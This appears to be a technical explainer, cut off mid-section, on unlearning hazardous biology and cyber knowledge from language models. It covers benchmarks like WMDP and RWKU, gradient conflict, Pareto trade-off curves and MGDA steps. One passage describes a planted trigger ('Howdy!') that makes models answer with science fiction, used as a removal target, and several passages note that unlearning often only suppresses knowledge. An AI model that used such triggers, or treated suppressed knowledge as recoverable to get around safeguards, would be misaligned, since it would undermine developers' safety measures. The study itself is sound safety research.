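# When removing one capability must damage others: what multi-objective optimization can show

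## Removing a capability as a problem with two goals

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen capability or piece of knowledge and keeps the rest. They were first developed to comply with privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers soon applied them to large language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment after another. These models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train their models to refuse questions on these subjects, but the knowledge stays in the model and a cleverly worded prompt can still draw it out, so researchers use unlearning to try to remove it.

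Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They had experts write 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Zephyr answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% after, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering many school and professional subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its score on the exam's college biology questions from 65.3% to 64.6%. But its score on the exam's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing.

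Li and colleagues attributed the loss of virology knowledge to a fault in their method, which in their words "unlearns too much". The text they used to protect the model's other abilities came from Wikipedia articles on many subjects, so nothing in the procedure protected virology in particular. They had also collected general biology papers for this purpose but didn't use them, because removal worked better when the protected text was unlike the dangerous text. With similar text, the model risked relearning what it had just lost. This is evidence against their explanation, since it suggests that ordinary and dangerous biology may rest partly on the same knowledge.

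The damage also varied a lot by subject. When Li and colleagues removed law from Zephyr with the same method, its score on jurisprudence dropped from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they removed physics, its score on mathematics dropped only from 34.6% to 33.5%, though that score was already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

### Unlearning as further training

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a short fragment of text. The loss on a passage measures how badly the model predicted it. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the passage, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For example, $-\log p$ is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The gradient of the loss has one number for each weight, and together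 these numbers give the direction in the space of possible weights in which the loss rises fastest. Training consists of many small steps in the opposite direction.

Unlearning is more of this kind of training, with different goals. The developer prepares a forget set, representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, representing what it should keep. For dangerous biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind their exam questions as the forget set. The forget loss, $L_f$, and the retain loss, $L_r$, are the average losses on these two sets. A retain set may contain nothing close to the target, as the virology result showed, so it helps to also track a neighbour loss, $L_n$, on useful material near the target in subject or skill.

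The two goals are then to raise $L_f$ and to keep $L_r$ and $L_n$ low. Let $g_f$ and $g_n$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the neighbour loss. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_f$ raises the forget loss as fast as possible and changes the neighbour loss by about $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_n$. If that dot product is positive, the step that forgets fastest also harms the neighbour, which is called gradient conflict. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises a forgetting objective, which flips the sign of the forget gradient, so a negative dot product marks the same conflict.

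### The standard methods

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by stepping along $g_f$ to increase the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They attributed this to updates that do not shrink on examples the model has already forgotten.

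Gradient difference adds the goal of retention. It raises the forget loss $L_f$ while lowering the retain loss $L_r$ by minimising $-L_f + \lambda L_r$, where the developer chooses $\lambda$ to set how much retention counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a bounded form of ascent. It multiplies the gradient for each forget example by $2p^\beta/(p^\beta + p_0^\beta)$, where $p$ is the text's probability under the current model, $p_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. The factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 1$, falls to about 0.02 when $p$ is a hundredth of $p_0$. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the weights drift from their starting values logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under plain ascent.

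Fan and colleagues' SimNPO keeps the bound but drops the comparison with the original model, adjusting for text length instead. They argued that NPO pushes too little on short answers and strongly memorised text, and too much on examples that are already easy to forget.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines it as training that pushes the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector and keeps the activations on retain text close to the original model's. In effect, this scrambles the model's processing of the target subject. The Zephyr result came from an earlier form of the method, called CUT, which took its direction from the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" and "You are an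 expert at", each followed by the same dangerous topic.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, reports that gradient-based methods now dominate the field. All the methods above are gradient-based. They start from the same trained weights and change them in many small steps, which affects what we can conclude from their failures.

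### Dominance, the Pareto front and Pareto stationarity

With two goals, there is usually no single best model. In multi-objective optimization, one model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

A walker in hilly country wants to stand high up and stay near a hut. Height represents the forget loss, and distance from the hut represents the neighbour loss. One spot dominates another if it is at least as high and at least as near, and strictly better on at least one of the two. The Pareto front is the set of height and distance pairs for the spots that no other spot dominates. Along this front, greater height always comes with greater distance from the hut.

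If the walker stands on the side of a small hill where uphill leads straight away from the hut, every small step that gains height also adds distance. This point is Pareto stationary, meaning that to first order no small step improves both goals. There may still be a crag across the valley, beyond the hut, that is both higher and closer to the hut, but the walker cannot tell from the slope underfoot, and the way there begins downhill. If uphill led only partly away from the hut, the walker could cut across the slope and gain height without adding distance, so gradient conflict alone does not make a point stationary.

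Training a neural network can stop at a point that is Pareto stationary but not Pareto optimal. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states that every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the reverse inference requires the objectives to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A language model's losses, as functions of its weights, do not have that shape. A developer also can't simply compute the true Pareto front to check. *STIMULUS* (2025) notes that finding a Pareto optimal point is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

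### Four senses of "unavoidable"

When a developer reports that removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model unavoidably damages some of its virology knowledge, "unavoidably" can mean different things, some much stronger than others, and each calls for a different response.

The weakest claim is that one particular algorithm damages other capabilities at every setting tried. Xiao and colleagues give a clear case in which almost all of the general damage came from how the algorithm combined its two goals. When they unlearned dangerous biology with SimNPO plus a retain loss, the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU score, which left it close to guessing. When they kept the same two losses and changed only the rule for combining their gradients into a step, the model kept 96.0%, while its accuracy on the dangerous questions was 28.2% instead of 26.1%. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge distant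 from the removed topic, and the new rule preserved neighbouring knowledge much less fully. On another benchmark, which scores neighbouring facts separately, it raised the neighbour score from 44.9 to 56.9, still far below the original 85.1, and the model forgot slightly less of what it was meant to forget.

Damage is locally unavoidable when no small change to the current weights removes the target capability without damaging others. Chen and colleagues make this precise for a single step. They fix a required rise in the forget loss and a maximum step length, then ask whether any step within that length achieves the rise without increasing the retain loss, using gradients to estimate both changes. In their extreme case, the forget and retain sets are identical, so no such step exists. The result applies only to the weights tested. More distant weights may still lack the target capability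 and preserve the others, in which case the developer should try larger changes.

The local test can also mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues point out that the two goals can become harder to reconcile after several rounds of unlearning the same data. The first steps may therefore leave other capabilities intact even if complete removal would badly damage them.

A stronger claim is that no edit of the trained model, of any size, can remove the target without damaging the neighbour. If that is true, further work on unlearning methods won't help, and the developer has to train a different model. Anyone who makes this claim has to state which edits count, because a large enough edit could overwrite every weight, which amounts to training a new model with the same architecture.

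The strongest claim is that the damage is unavoidable for any model, however it is trained. This could be true only because of the subject matter. If a harmless question about how a virus enters a cell and a dangerous question depend on the same fact, a model cannot have the fact for one question and lack it for the other, so the developer can only choose which loss to accept. A single counterexample would refute the claim, such as a model trained on data without the dangerous material that lacks the target capability but is just as good at the rest of virology.

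### Why a trade-off curve does not settle the matter

Most of the evidence on collateral damage comes as a trade-off curve. Experimenters run a method at many settings, plot how much of the target capability each resulting model has lost against how much of its other capabilities it has kept, and join the best points. Along the curve, more removal nearly always comes with more damage. The curve shows only the best results so far, though many papers call it a Pareto front, which readers may mistake for a limit on what is possible.

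A better algorithm or a different choice of data can move such a curve. When Zhang and colleagues introduced NPO, they tested it on a benchmark of 200 invented authors, where a model had to forget a tenth of them. No version of gradient ascent achieved meaningful forgetting, but NPO with a retain loss did, while preserving most of the model's general ability. The earlier curve was therefore not a limit, and it was surpassed within months. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, moved the curve without changing the unlearning algorithm, by choosing different examples for the forget and retain sets. Their selection outperformed sets drawn from correctly labelled data.

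There is also a mathematical reason for suspicion. A common way to draw a curve is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, as gradient difference does, and to vary the weight. *STIMULUS* points out that weighted sums can reach only the convex hull of the front. Where the true front bends inwards, no choice of weight can reach its points, even with a perfect optimizer.

Some of the damage from unlearning can be avoided with a different method, but it may remain unclear how much of the rest is avoidable. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models harmless exam questions, each preceded by a question on dangerous biology or computer security. The original Zephyr answered 55.9% of the harmless questions correctly. The RMU version answered only 29.5% correctly, although its ordinary MMLU score was nearly intact. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model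 answered chlorophyll if it saw the question alone, but produced nonsense if a preface about biosecurity came first. Ling and colleagues' method moves activations on forget text towards nearby activations from harmless text, whereas RMU moves them towards a random vector. A model unlearned this way scored 42.2% in the same setting, and 29.8% on the dangerous biology questions, compared with RMU's 28.6%.

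So about half of RMU's 26-point loss was avoidable at close to the same level of removal. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the new method dominated RMU on these two measures, removing more of the dangerous biology and leaving the model able to answer more harmless questions. But the new method still lost almost 14 points on Zephyr, and the plot doesn't show whether the next method will recover those too.

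The better argument for a real limit starts with how regular the damage is. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that harm faded with distance from the forget set for every pairing of model and algorithm it tested. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance inside the model and likewise found the most damage on the retained examples whose activations were closest to those of the forget set. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), the experimenters removed one set of a scientific paper's claims from a model and checked whether a second set was damaged. This happened for some papers but not others, and the pattern was similar across all six combinations of algorithm and forget set. They concluded that the spillover was a property of the papers, regardless of the algorithm.

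That is good evidence against a quirk of one algorithm, but much weaker evidence for any of the three stronger claims. The points on a curve are finished models, many steps from the start, so they do not show whether a harmless step was available at the original weights. They come from a handful of related procedures, which leave most possible edits untried. They also all descend from a model that had already learned the target, so they provide no evidence about models that never learned it. A curve can prove that the damage was avoidable if it includes one model that has lost the target and kept the neighbour intact, but it cannot prove that the damage was unavoidable.

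## Choosing what to measure and drawing the trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots the danger left in a model against the damage to its other capabilities, and the experimenter has to choose a test for each. The same unlearned model can look almost unharmed on one test and badly damaged on another. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a benchmark's design determines what counts as the target and what counts as knowledge worth keeping. A test with no questions on topics close to the target will miss damage there. A badly tuned method will also cause damage that better tuning would have avoided.

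### What WMDP, MMLU and RWKU test

WMDP, an exam by Li and colleagues, measures the target capability. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the dangerous material, because publishing questions on that material directly would help attackers. Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the private ones. But a model can pass a multiple-choice exam by recalling facts from papers it saw in training, and its score can't show whether it could combine those facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

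MMLU measures what the model has kept. It covers 57 subjects (*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026), most of them far from biology. If every subject counts equally, a 26-point drop in one lowers the average by less than half a point, so the scores by subject are more informative. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues shortened WMDP to 3,668 questions, replaced CUT with RMU, and removed dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security together from three models. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions each model answered correctly before and after the removal.

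| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The damage was concentrated in the two subjects nearest the targets. Yi lost 38 points in computer security but only 2 points overall. These subject tests are short. Computer security has 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, so Mixtral's small gain in college computer science could easily be sampling error. The falls in virology and computer security are much too large to be explained that way.

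The method also affects how concentrated the damage is. SCRUB, an older method, trains a model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. It lowered Zephyr's virology score by 12 points and its college biology score by almost 15. The model still answered 43.8% of the dangerous biology questions correctly, compared with 31.2% after RMU. A developer who looked only at virology would prefer SCRUB, even though it removed much less of the target capability.

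*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge near the target with far more questions. Its targets are 200 famous people, and the neighbouring knowledge comes from pages linked from each person's Wikipedia article. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. There are 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbours. The researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could already answer, so a wrong answer after unlearning usually means that the model has lost the knowledge. They scored each answer by how much of the reference answer's wording it reproduced, up to a maximum of 100.

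Before unlearning, Llama 3 scored 79.6 on the targets and 90.7 on the neighbours. Three of the runs brought the target score down to about 42, which makes their side effects easy to compare:

| Run | Targets | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent on text the model wrote about the person | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text about the person | 41.4 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
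| Training the model to prefer invented facts about the person | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |

The three runs score about the same on MMLU, though their neighbour scores differ by as much as 24 points. TriviaQA, a general quiz, also tests mostly knowledge far from the target, but its scores differ clearly between the runs. This is probably because the model has to produce an answer on TriviaQA, while on MMLU it only has to pick one from a list. Distance from the target therefore only partly explains why MMLU misses damage.

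Jin and colleagues chose people as the targets in RWKU because facts about a person have clearer boundaries than an ability such as hazardous knowledge. This makes precise scoring possible, but much of the difficulty in removing dangerous biology is that its boundaries are blurred. A method that removes knowledge of Stephen King while preserving knowledge of a film's cast may still be unable to separate weapons research from vaccine research.

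### Loss, accuracy and the form of the question

An experimenter can measure either side of the trade-off by loss or by accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers this to 0.4, with 0.2 on each of the three wrong options. The loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.92, but accuracy stays the same because the correct option is still the most probable. If the probability falls to 0.24, with the rest spread evenly, the model gets the question wrong. Loss reflects gradual changes that can leave accuracy unchanged, and it has a gradient that training can follow. Accuracy is closer to what a user would notice.

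Once a model can no longer produce useful information about the target, raising its loss on the target further removes no more danger and can still harm neighbouring capabilities. Averaging over all the words in a text can also hide what the model has lost. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates this with a nine-token answer about the parents of an invented author. After unlearning, the model no longer predicts "florist", "game" or "developer", the tokens that give the parents' occupations, but it still predicts the other six. An average that counts every token equally would therefore show that the model had kept two thirds of the answer.

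The form of the question also matters. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about each target. The model's score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in models that take images as well as text. Its benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real-world concepts, including people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Applying RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B cut its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the targets from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question named the target in words. Some removals only suppress a capability, so their trade-off curves understate how much real removal would damage other capabilities.

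### New examples and old knowledge

The scores also depend on whether the test examples were used in the unlearning. For each concept in GEMMU, Chew and colleagues trained on five images and tested on ten others, with reworded questions. Scores on the training examples could overstate both forgetting and retention compared with scores on the new examples. The gap was much wider for questions with images than for text-only questions.

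*OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares unlearning methods for text models, defends testing on the forget set itself. It argues that the developer wants to remove exactly this material and may check it as often as necessary before release. This is reasonable for a password or credit card number, as Chew and colleagues also allow, but a poor fit for a dangerous capability, because an attacker will not ask about the exact sentences in the forget set. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by unlearning on research papers and testing on questions not used in unlearning.

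Retain-side test questions can be new and still cover only subjects in the retain set. GEMMU's test questions cover the same concepts as its retain set, with different pictures and wording. *RepSelect* (2026) uses RWKU in a similar way. It removes knowledge of ten people at once, uses passages about the next ten as the retain set, and tests for damage to neighbours with questions about that second ten. A good score on such questions shows that a method can spare neighbours the developer named in advance. Nobody can list every subject near dangerous biology, so a trade-off curve for that case also needs questions on neighbouring subjects outside the retain set.

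Another choice is whether to remove something the model learned in its original training or something the experimenters added afterwards. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, uses knowledge that the experimenters add by fine-tuning. We know a good solution exists here, because the experimenters can go back to the original model and fine-tune it only on the authors it should keep. Collateral damage on such a benchmark is therefore a failure of the unlearning method, and gives almost no evidence about whether a limit exists for knowledge from pretraining.

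Knowledge added by fine-tuning also seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Chew and colleagues compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, using NPO with the same settings. The added knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. They suggest that pretrained knowledge is more entangled with other useful knowledge, and under strong assumptions they derive a minimum amount of damage that removing it must cause. The speed of forgetting alone doesn't establish entanglement, since a real landmark may have appeared thousands of times in training and an invented one only during a short fine-tuning run. For questions about dangerous capabilities, it is still safer to test knowledge from pretraining, as WMDP and RWKU both do.

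### Drawing the curve

The main settings to vary when drawing a curve are usually the number of training steps, the learning rate (which controls the size of each step), and the weight on retention. Each method needs its own search, because a learning rate that suits one can be useless for another.

Chew and colleagues show that comparing methods at the same learning rate can be misleading. They compared RMU with KL Min, which performs gradient ascent on the forget set and penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, RMU performed clearly better at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL Min appeared to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min performed far better. Even a single method can go from having no effect to succeeding within a narrow range of learning rates. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to say "I don't know" about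 certain fruits, three of the four learning rates left its accuracy on one set of picture questions essentially unchanged, and only the highest worked.

Work on text models supports this. *ShadowBench* (2026) needed a higher learning rate for NPO than for other methods on one model, because a penalty for changing the model's predictions limited forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned every method separately on each benchmark, and cites earlier work in which methods needed much smaller learning rates on RWKU than on a question-answering dataset. Its automatic search also gave the top score to a run in which the model had not forgotten enough, and the experimenters had to discard that run. *OpenUnlearning* guards against this by tuning on the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low whenever either score is low.

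After separate tuning, two of the oldest and simplest methods did best on GEMMU. GADiff, the gradient difference method, ranked first of nine on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. SCRUB ranked fourth on LLaVA and first on Qwen3-VL-8B. MANU, a newer method that had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth and fifth, respectively. This is good evidence that some reported progress came from unequal tuning. The ranking is still uncertain, because on Qwen3-VL-8B six of the eight methods with a learning rate ended up with the highest rate in their search range. A wider search might have improved them and changed the order.

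The ranking also hides a lot of damage. Chew and colleagues ranked methods by average accuracy on retained concepts minus average accuracy on targets. On LLaVA, GADiff cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%, the largest loss of any method. But its average across all six kinds of retained question rose from 56.8 to 62.6, because further training on the retained concepts improved its written and fill-in-the-blank answers. The score also rewards pushing accuracy on targets below chance. After GADiff, the model answered 4.3% of the picture questions about targets correctly, while a model with no knowledge of the targets would get about 25% by guessing among the four options. If we count every multiple-choice score below 25% as 25%, GADiff still comes first on LLaVA, but a developer who needs the retained concepts intact would have little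 use for it.

The experimenter should also run each setting with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. GEMMU used only one, and less than half a point separates its second and third methods on LLaVA. With several seeds, the experimenter can average the results for each setting and see how much they vary. It is best to do this before picking out the top points, because a curve built from the luckiest run at each level of forgetting will look better than what the method normally achieves.

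The next step is to discard every dominated point. The remaining points form that method's trade-off curve. Comparing two curves at the same level of remaining danger shows which method damages neighbours less. If that level isn't matched, a method that removes very little can look precise. In RWKU, NPO left Llama 3 with a neighbour score of 72.6 when it changed all the weights, and 86.7 when it trained only a small set of added weights. But the second version had barely forgotten the targets, scoring 69.7 on them compared with 26.2 for the first, so both results could lie on the same trade-off curve.

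Shkabrii and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting one model per method, since the rule for picking that model can affect which method ranks first. They instead run each method across a range of settings and rank the methods by the area under the whole curve. But some of that area can come from models that have forgotten too little to be released safely. For a developer with a fixed safety requirement, the damage at that requirement matters more than the total area.

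The experimenter also has to decide where forgetting should stop. The natural reference is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. It can still partly predict the missing text because it knows the language and related facts. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) found that even a model retrained on the retain set alone falls well short of the extreme forgetting scores that some methods pursue. Any damage from pushing the forget loss past the retrained model's level is avoidable, since the developer could have stopped earlier.

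Retraining is practical for invented authors but rarely for knowledge from pretraining. Shkabrii and colleagues use a retrained model where they can and chance accuracy elsewhere (25% on WMDP). Chance may be too strict. A model that had learned only harmless biology could probably rule out some wrong answers and score above 25%, so forcing a model down to chance could also destroy harmless knowledge.

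### Weighted sums and constraints

A small example shows how a sweep over weighted sums can miss a useful trade-off. Suppose only three models are possible, and we write each as (remaining danger, neighbour damage):

- A is (0, 1). It has lost the whole target capability and all of the neighbouring one.
- B is (0.6, 0.6).
- C is (1, 0). This is the original model.

B is Pareto optimal. A is less dangerous but more damaged, and C is less damaged but more dangerous, so neither dominates it. Now minimise the weighted sum

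$$w \times \text{danger} + (1-w) \times \text{damage}$$

for some weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The totals are $1-w$ for A, $0.6$ for B and $w$ for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so A or C always beats B. An experimenter who tried every possible weight would find only the two extremes and might conclude that there was no middle course.

This is because B lies on the worse side of the straight line between A and C. The midpoint of that line, (0.5, 0.5), is better than B on both measures, but no single model is at that point. A developer could reach it on average by serving A to half the users and C to the other half. That would be a poor safety measure, since anyone who got access to C would have the full dangerous capability.

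The developer can handle this case with a constraint, setting a limit on damage instead of choosing a weight, and then looking for the least dangerous model within that limit. With a limit of 0.6, B and C qualify, and B is less dangerous. By varying the limit, the developer can reach every point on the Pareto front, including points on the non-convex parts that weighted sums miss.

Entesari and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They minimise a forgetting objective while requiring the retain loss to stay below $(1+\alpha)$ times its original value, where the developer chooses $\alpha$. They argue that this suits unlearning because the original model already does well on the retain set and doesn't need to improve there. Their algorithm multiplies any excess retain loss by a penalty $\lambda$. The penalty grows while the loss is above the limit and shrinks towards zero while it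 is below, so that training then mainly reduces the forgetting objective.

But this algorithm still minimises a weighted sum at each moment, so it can inherit the same weakness. In the example, with the limit at 0.6, it minimises

$$\text{danger} + \lambda(\text{damage} - 0.6).$$

The totals are $0.4\lambda$ for A, $0.6$ for B and $1-0.6\lambda$ for C. When $\lambda$ is below 1, A has the lowest total but breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 1, C has the lowest total and is well within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls. If the algorithm fully minimised the total each time, it would swing between A and C and never settle on B. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee relies on convex losses and may not hold exactly for a real network, though they expect large models to be flexible enough to come close. In practice, it helps to save many intermediate models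 during training and then apply the limit to them, which will find a model like B if training passed through one.

Whether a weighted sum can find B also depends on the scale of the measures. If we square both measures, A and C stay where they are and B moves to (0.36, 0.36). With equal weights, B then totals 0.36 while A and C each total 0.5, so the weighted sum picks B. Squaring keeps the scores on each measure in the same order, so it does not change which models dominate which. A gap in the middle of a curve may therefore come from the choice of scale. Switching from loss to accuracy can change the order of the models, so a model that was dominated under one measure may not be under the other.

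### Moving the curve with better data

The choice of forget set and retain set can matter as much as the algorithm. RWKU provides neither, so Jin and colleagues compared two kinds of forget text for Llama 3. Gradient ascent on descriptions written by the model itself produced almost the same forgetting as gradient ascent on Wikipedia text, but left the neighbour score 11 points higher. They suggest that the Wikipedia text contained much irrelevant knowledge, which the method damaged along with the target, while the model's own descriptions were closer to what it had memorised. On Phi-3, a smaller model, the two runs ended at very different levels of forgetting, so they can't be compared in the same way.

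Liu and colleagues use gradients to choose both the forget set and the retain set. They compute the gradient for a single unwanted output, then put training examples with gradients in a similar direction into the forget set and examples with gradients in the opposite direction into the retain set. To reduce the computation needed for the search, they compress each gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection. In one experiment, they trained models to answer with science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!" and then tried to remove that behavior.

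They tested all eight combinations of two models, two algorithms and two sets of added knowledge. Their selection beat correctly labelled data in seven of the eight on their summary measure, the distance from perfect forgetting and retention. On dominance, a stricter test, it won in only one. In the other seven it did better on one goal and worse on the other, so it may have moved results along the same trade-off curve rather than produced a better curve.

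To isolate the effect of the retain set, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept their forget set but replaced the chosen retain examples with random ones. The full selection dominated this version in four of the eight combinations, and in the rest it did better on one goal and worse on the other. Among those four, retention improved most on the science-fiction task, where the score rose from 0.511 to 0.555 and forgetting also increased slightly. The retention questions were unrelated to the target, so this shows better protection of distant knowledge, not of closely related knowledge.

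Protecting the target's neighbours probably requires including some of them in the retain set. Experimenters can choose them by subject, by links between articles, or by how much their activations overlap with the target's. Li and colleagues left out general biology papers to avoid relearning, but this relearning may not happen with every algorithm, and they released the papers so that others could try them. Until someone has tried several reasonable retain sets, a WMDP curve can't show how much of the damage to virology a better choice would prevent.

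## Testing whether a small step can remove the capability without harm

A developer can use gradients to test whether every small update that weakens the target capability in a given model also damages neighbouring ones, which a trade-off curve cannot show. The test needs only the forget gradient $g_f$ and the neighbour gradient $g_n$, so the developer can run it before unlearning begins.

### When no small step improves both goals

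If the developer changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the forget loss changes by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and the neighbour loss by about $g_n \cdot \Delta w$. The step improves both goals if the first change is positive and the second is negative.

The usual definition of Pareto stationarity assumes that every objective should go down, so we replace the forget loss with its negative, which has the gradient $-g_f$. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the two gradients is zero:

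$$\lambda g_n + (1-\lambda)(-g_f) = 0, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

This can happen in three ways. If $\lambda = 1$, the neighbour gradient is zero, and if $\lambda = 0$, the forget gradient is zero. For any value in between, $g_n$ is a positive multiple of $g_f$, so the gradients point in the same direction. Every small step that raises one loss therefore raises the other in a fixed proportion. For example, if $g_n = 2g_f$, a step that adds 0.01 to the forget loss adds 0.02 to the neighbour loss, whatever the step's direction.

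In all other cases, some small step weakens the target capability while improving the others. This is true even when the gradients are only ten degrees apart and the two goals conflict strongly. Two gradients from different data, each with billions of components, will almost never line up exactly.

### The MGDA step

*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) showed how to construct a step that improves every objective at once. For unlearning, if $g_n$ and $-g_f$ are drawn as arrows from the same origin, $v$ is the vector from the origin to the nearest point on the line segment between their tips. The algorithm moves the weights a small distance along $-v$.

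This works because $v$ is the shortest vector that reaches the line. If we slide its tip a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the tip of $g_n$, its squared length becomes

$$\|v\|^2 + 2t\, v\cdot(g_n - v) + t^2\|g_n - v\|^2.$$

If $v\cdot(g_n - v)$ were negative, a small enough $t$ would give a shorter vector, which is impossible. So $g_n \cdot v$ is at least $\|v\|^2$, and the same argument applies to $-g_f$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $-v$ therefore lowers the neighbour loss and raises the forget loss, each by at least about $\eta\|v\|^2$. If $v$ is zero, the line passes through the origin and the model is Pareto stationary.

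Take a model with only two weights, where $g_n = (1, 0)$ and $g_f = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so they conflict. A step along $g_f$ itself raises the forget loss by 1 and the neighbour loss by 0.6, multiplied by the step size. For MGDA, we join $(1, 0)$ to $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Both arrows have length 1, so the nearest point to the origin is halfway along, at $v = (0.2, -0.4)$, and the step is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The neighbour loss changes by

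$$1 \times (-0.2) + 0 \times 0.4 = -0.2$$

and the forget loss by

$$0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

Both goals improve by the step size times $\|v\|^2 = 0.2$. Gradient conflict therefore rules out the most direct step, but it doesn't make harm unavoidable.

The MGDA step raises the forget loss by 0.45 per unit of distance, compared with 1 for a step along $g_f$. A developer who only needs the neighbour loss to stay level can step along $(0, 1)$ instead, which raises the forget loss by 0.8 per unit. In general, the fastest harmless step raises the forget loss by $\|g_f\|\sin\theta$ per unit, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the dot product in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.6, a harmless step would still exist, but the MGDA step would improve each goal by only 0.005 instead of 0.2.

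Some results concern only one direction at a time, so they don't rule out a harmless step that combines several. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits an update to a weight matrix into separate directions. It states that along any single direction where the two gradients conflict strongly enough, a step that improves one goal must worsen the other. To see how a combination can avoid this harm, suppose $g_n = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (1, 3)$. Changing either weight alone moves both losses in the same direction. If we lower the first weight and raise the second by the same small amount, the neighbour loss stays level and the forget loss goes up.

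### Requiring a set amount of forgetting

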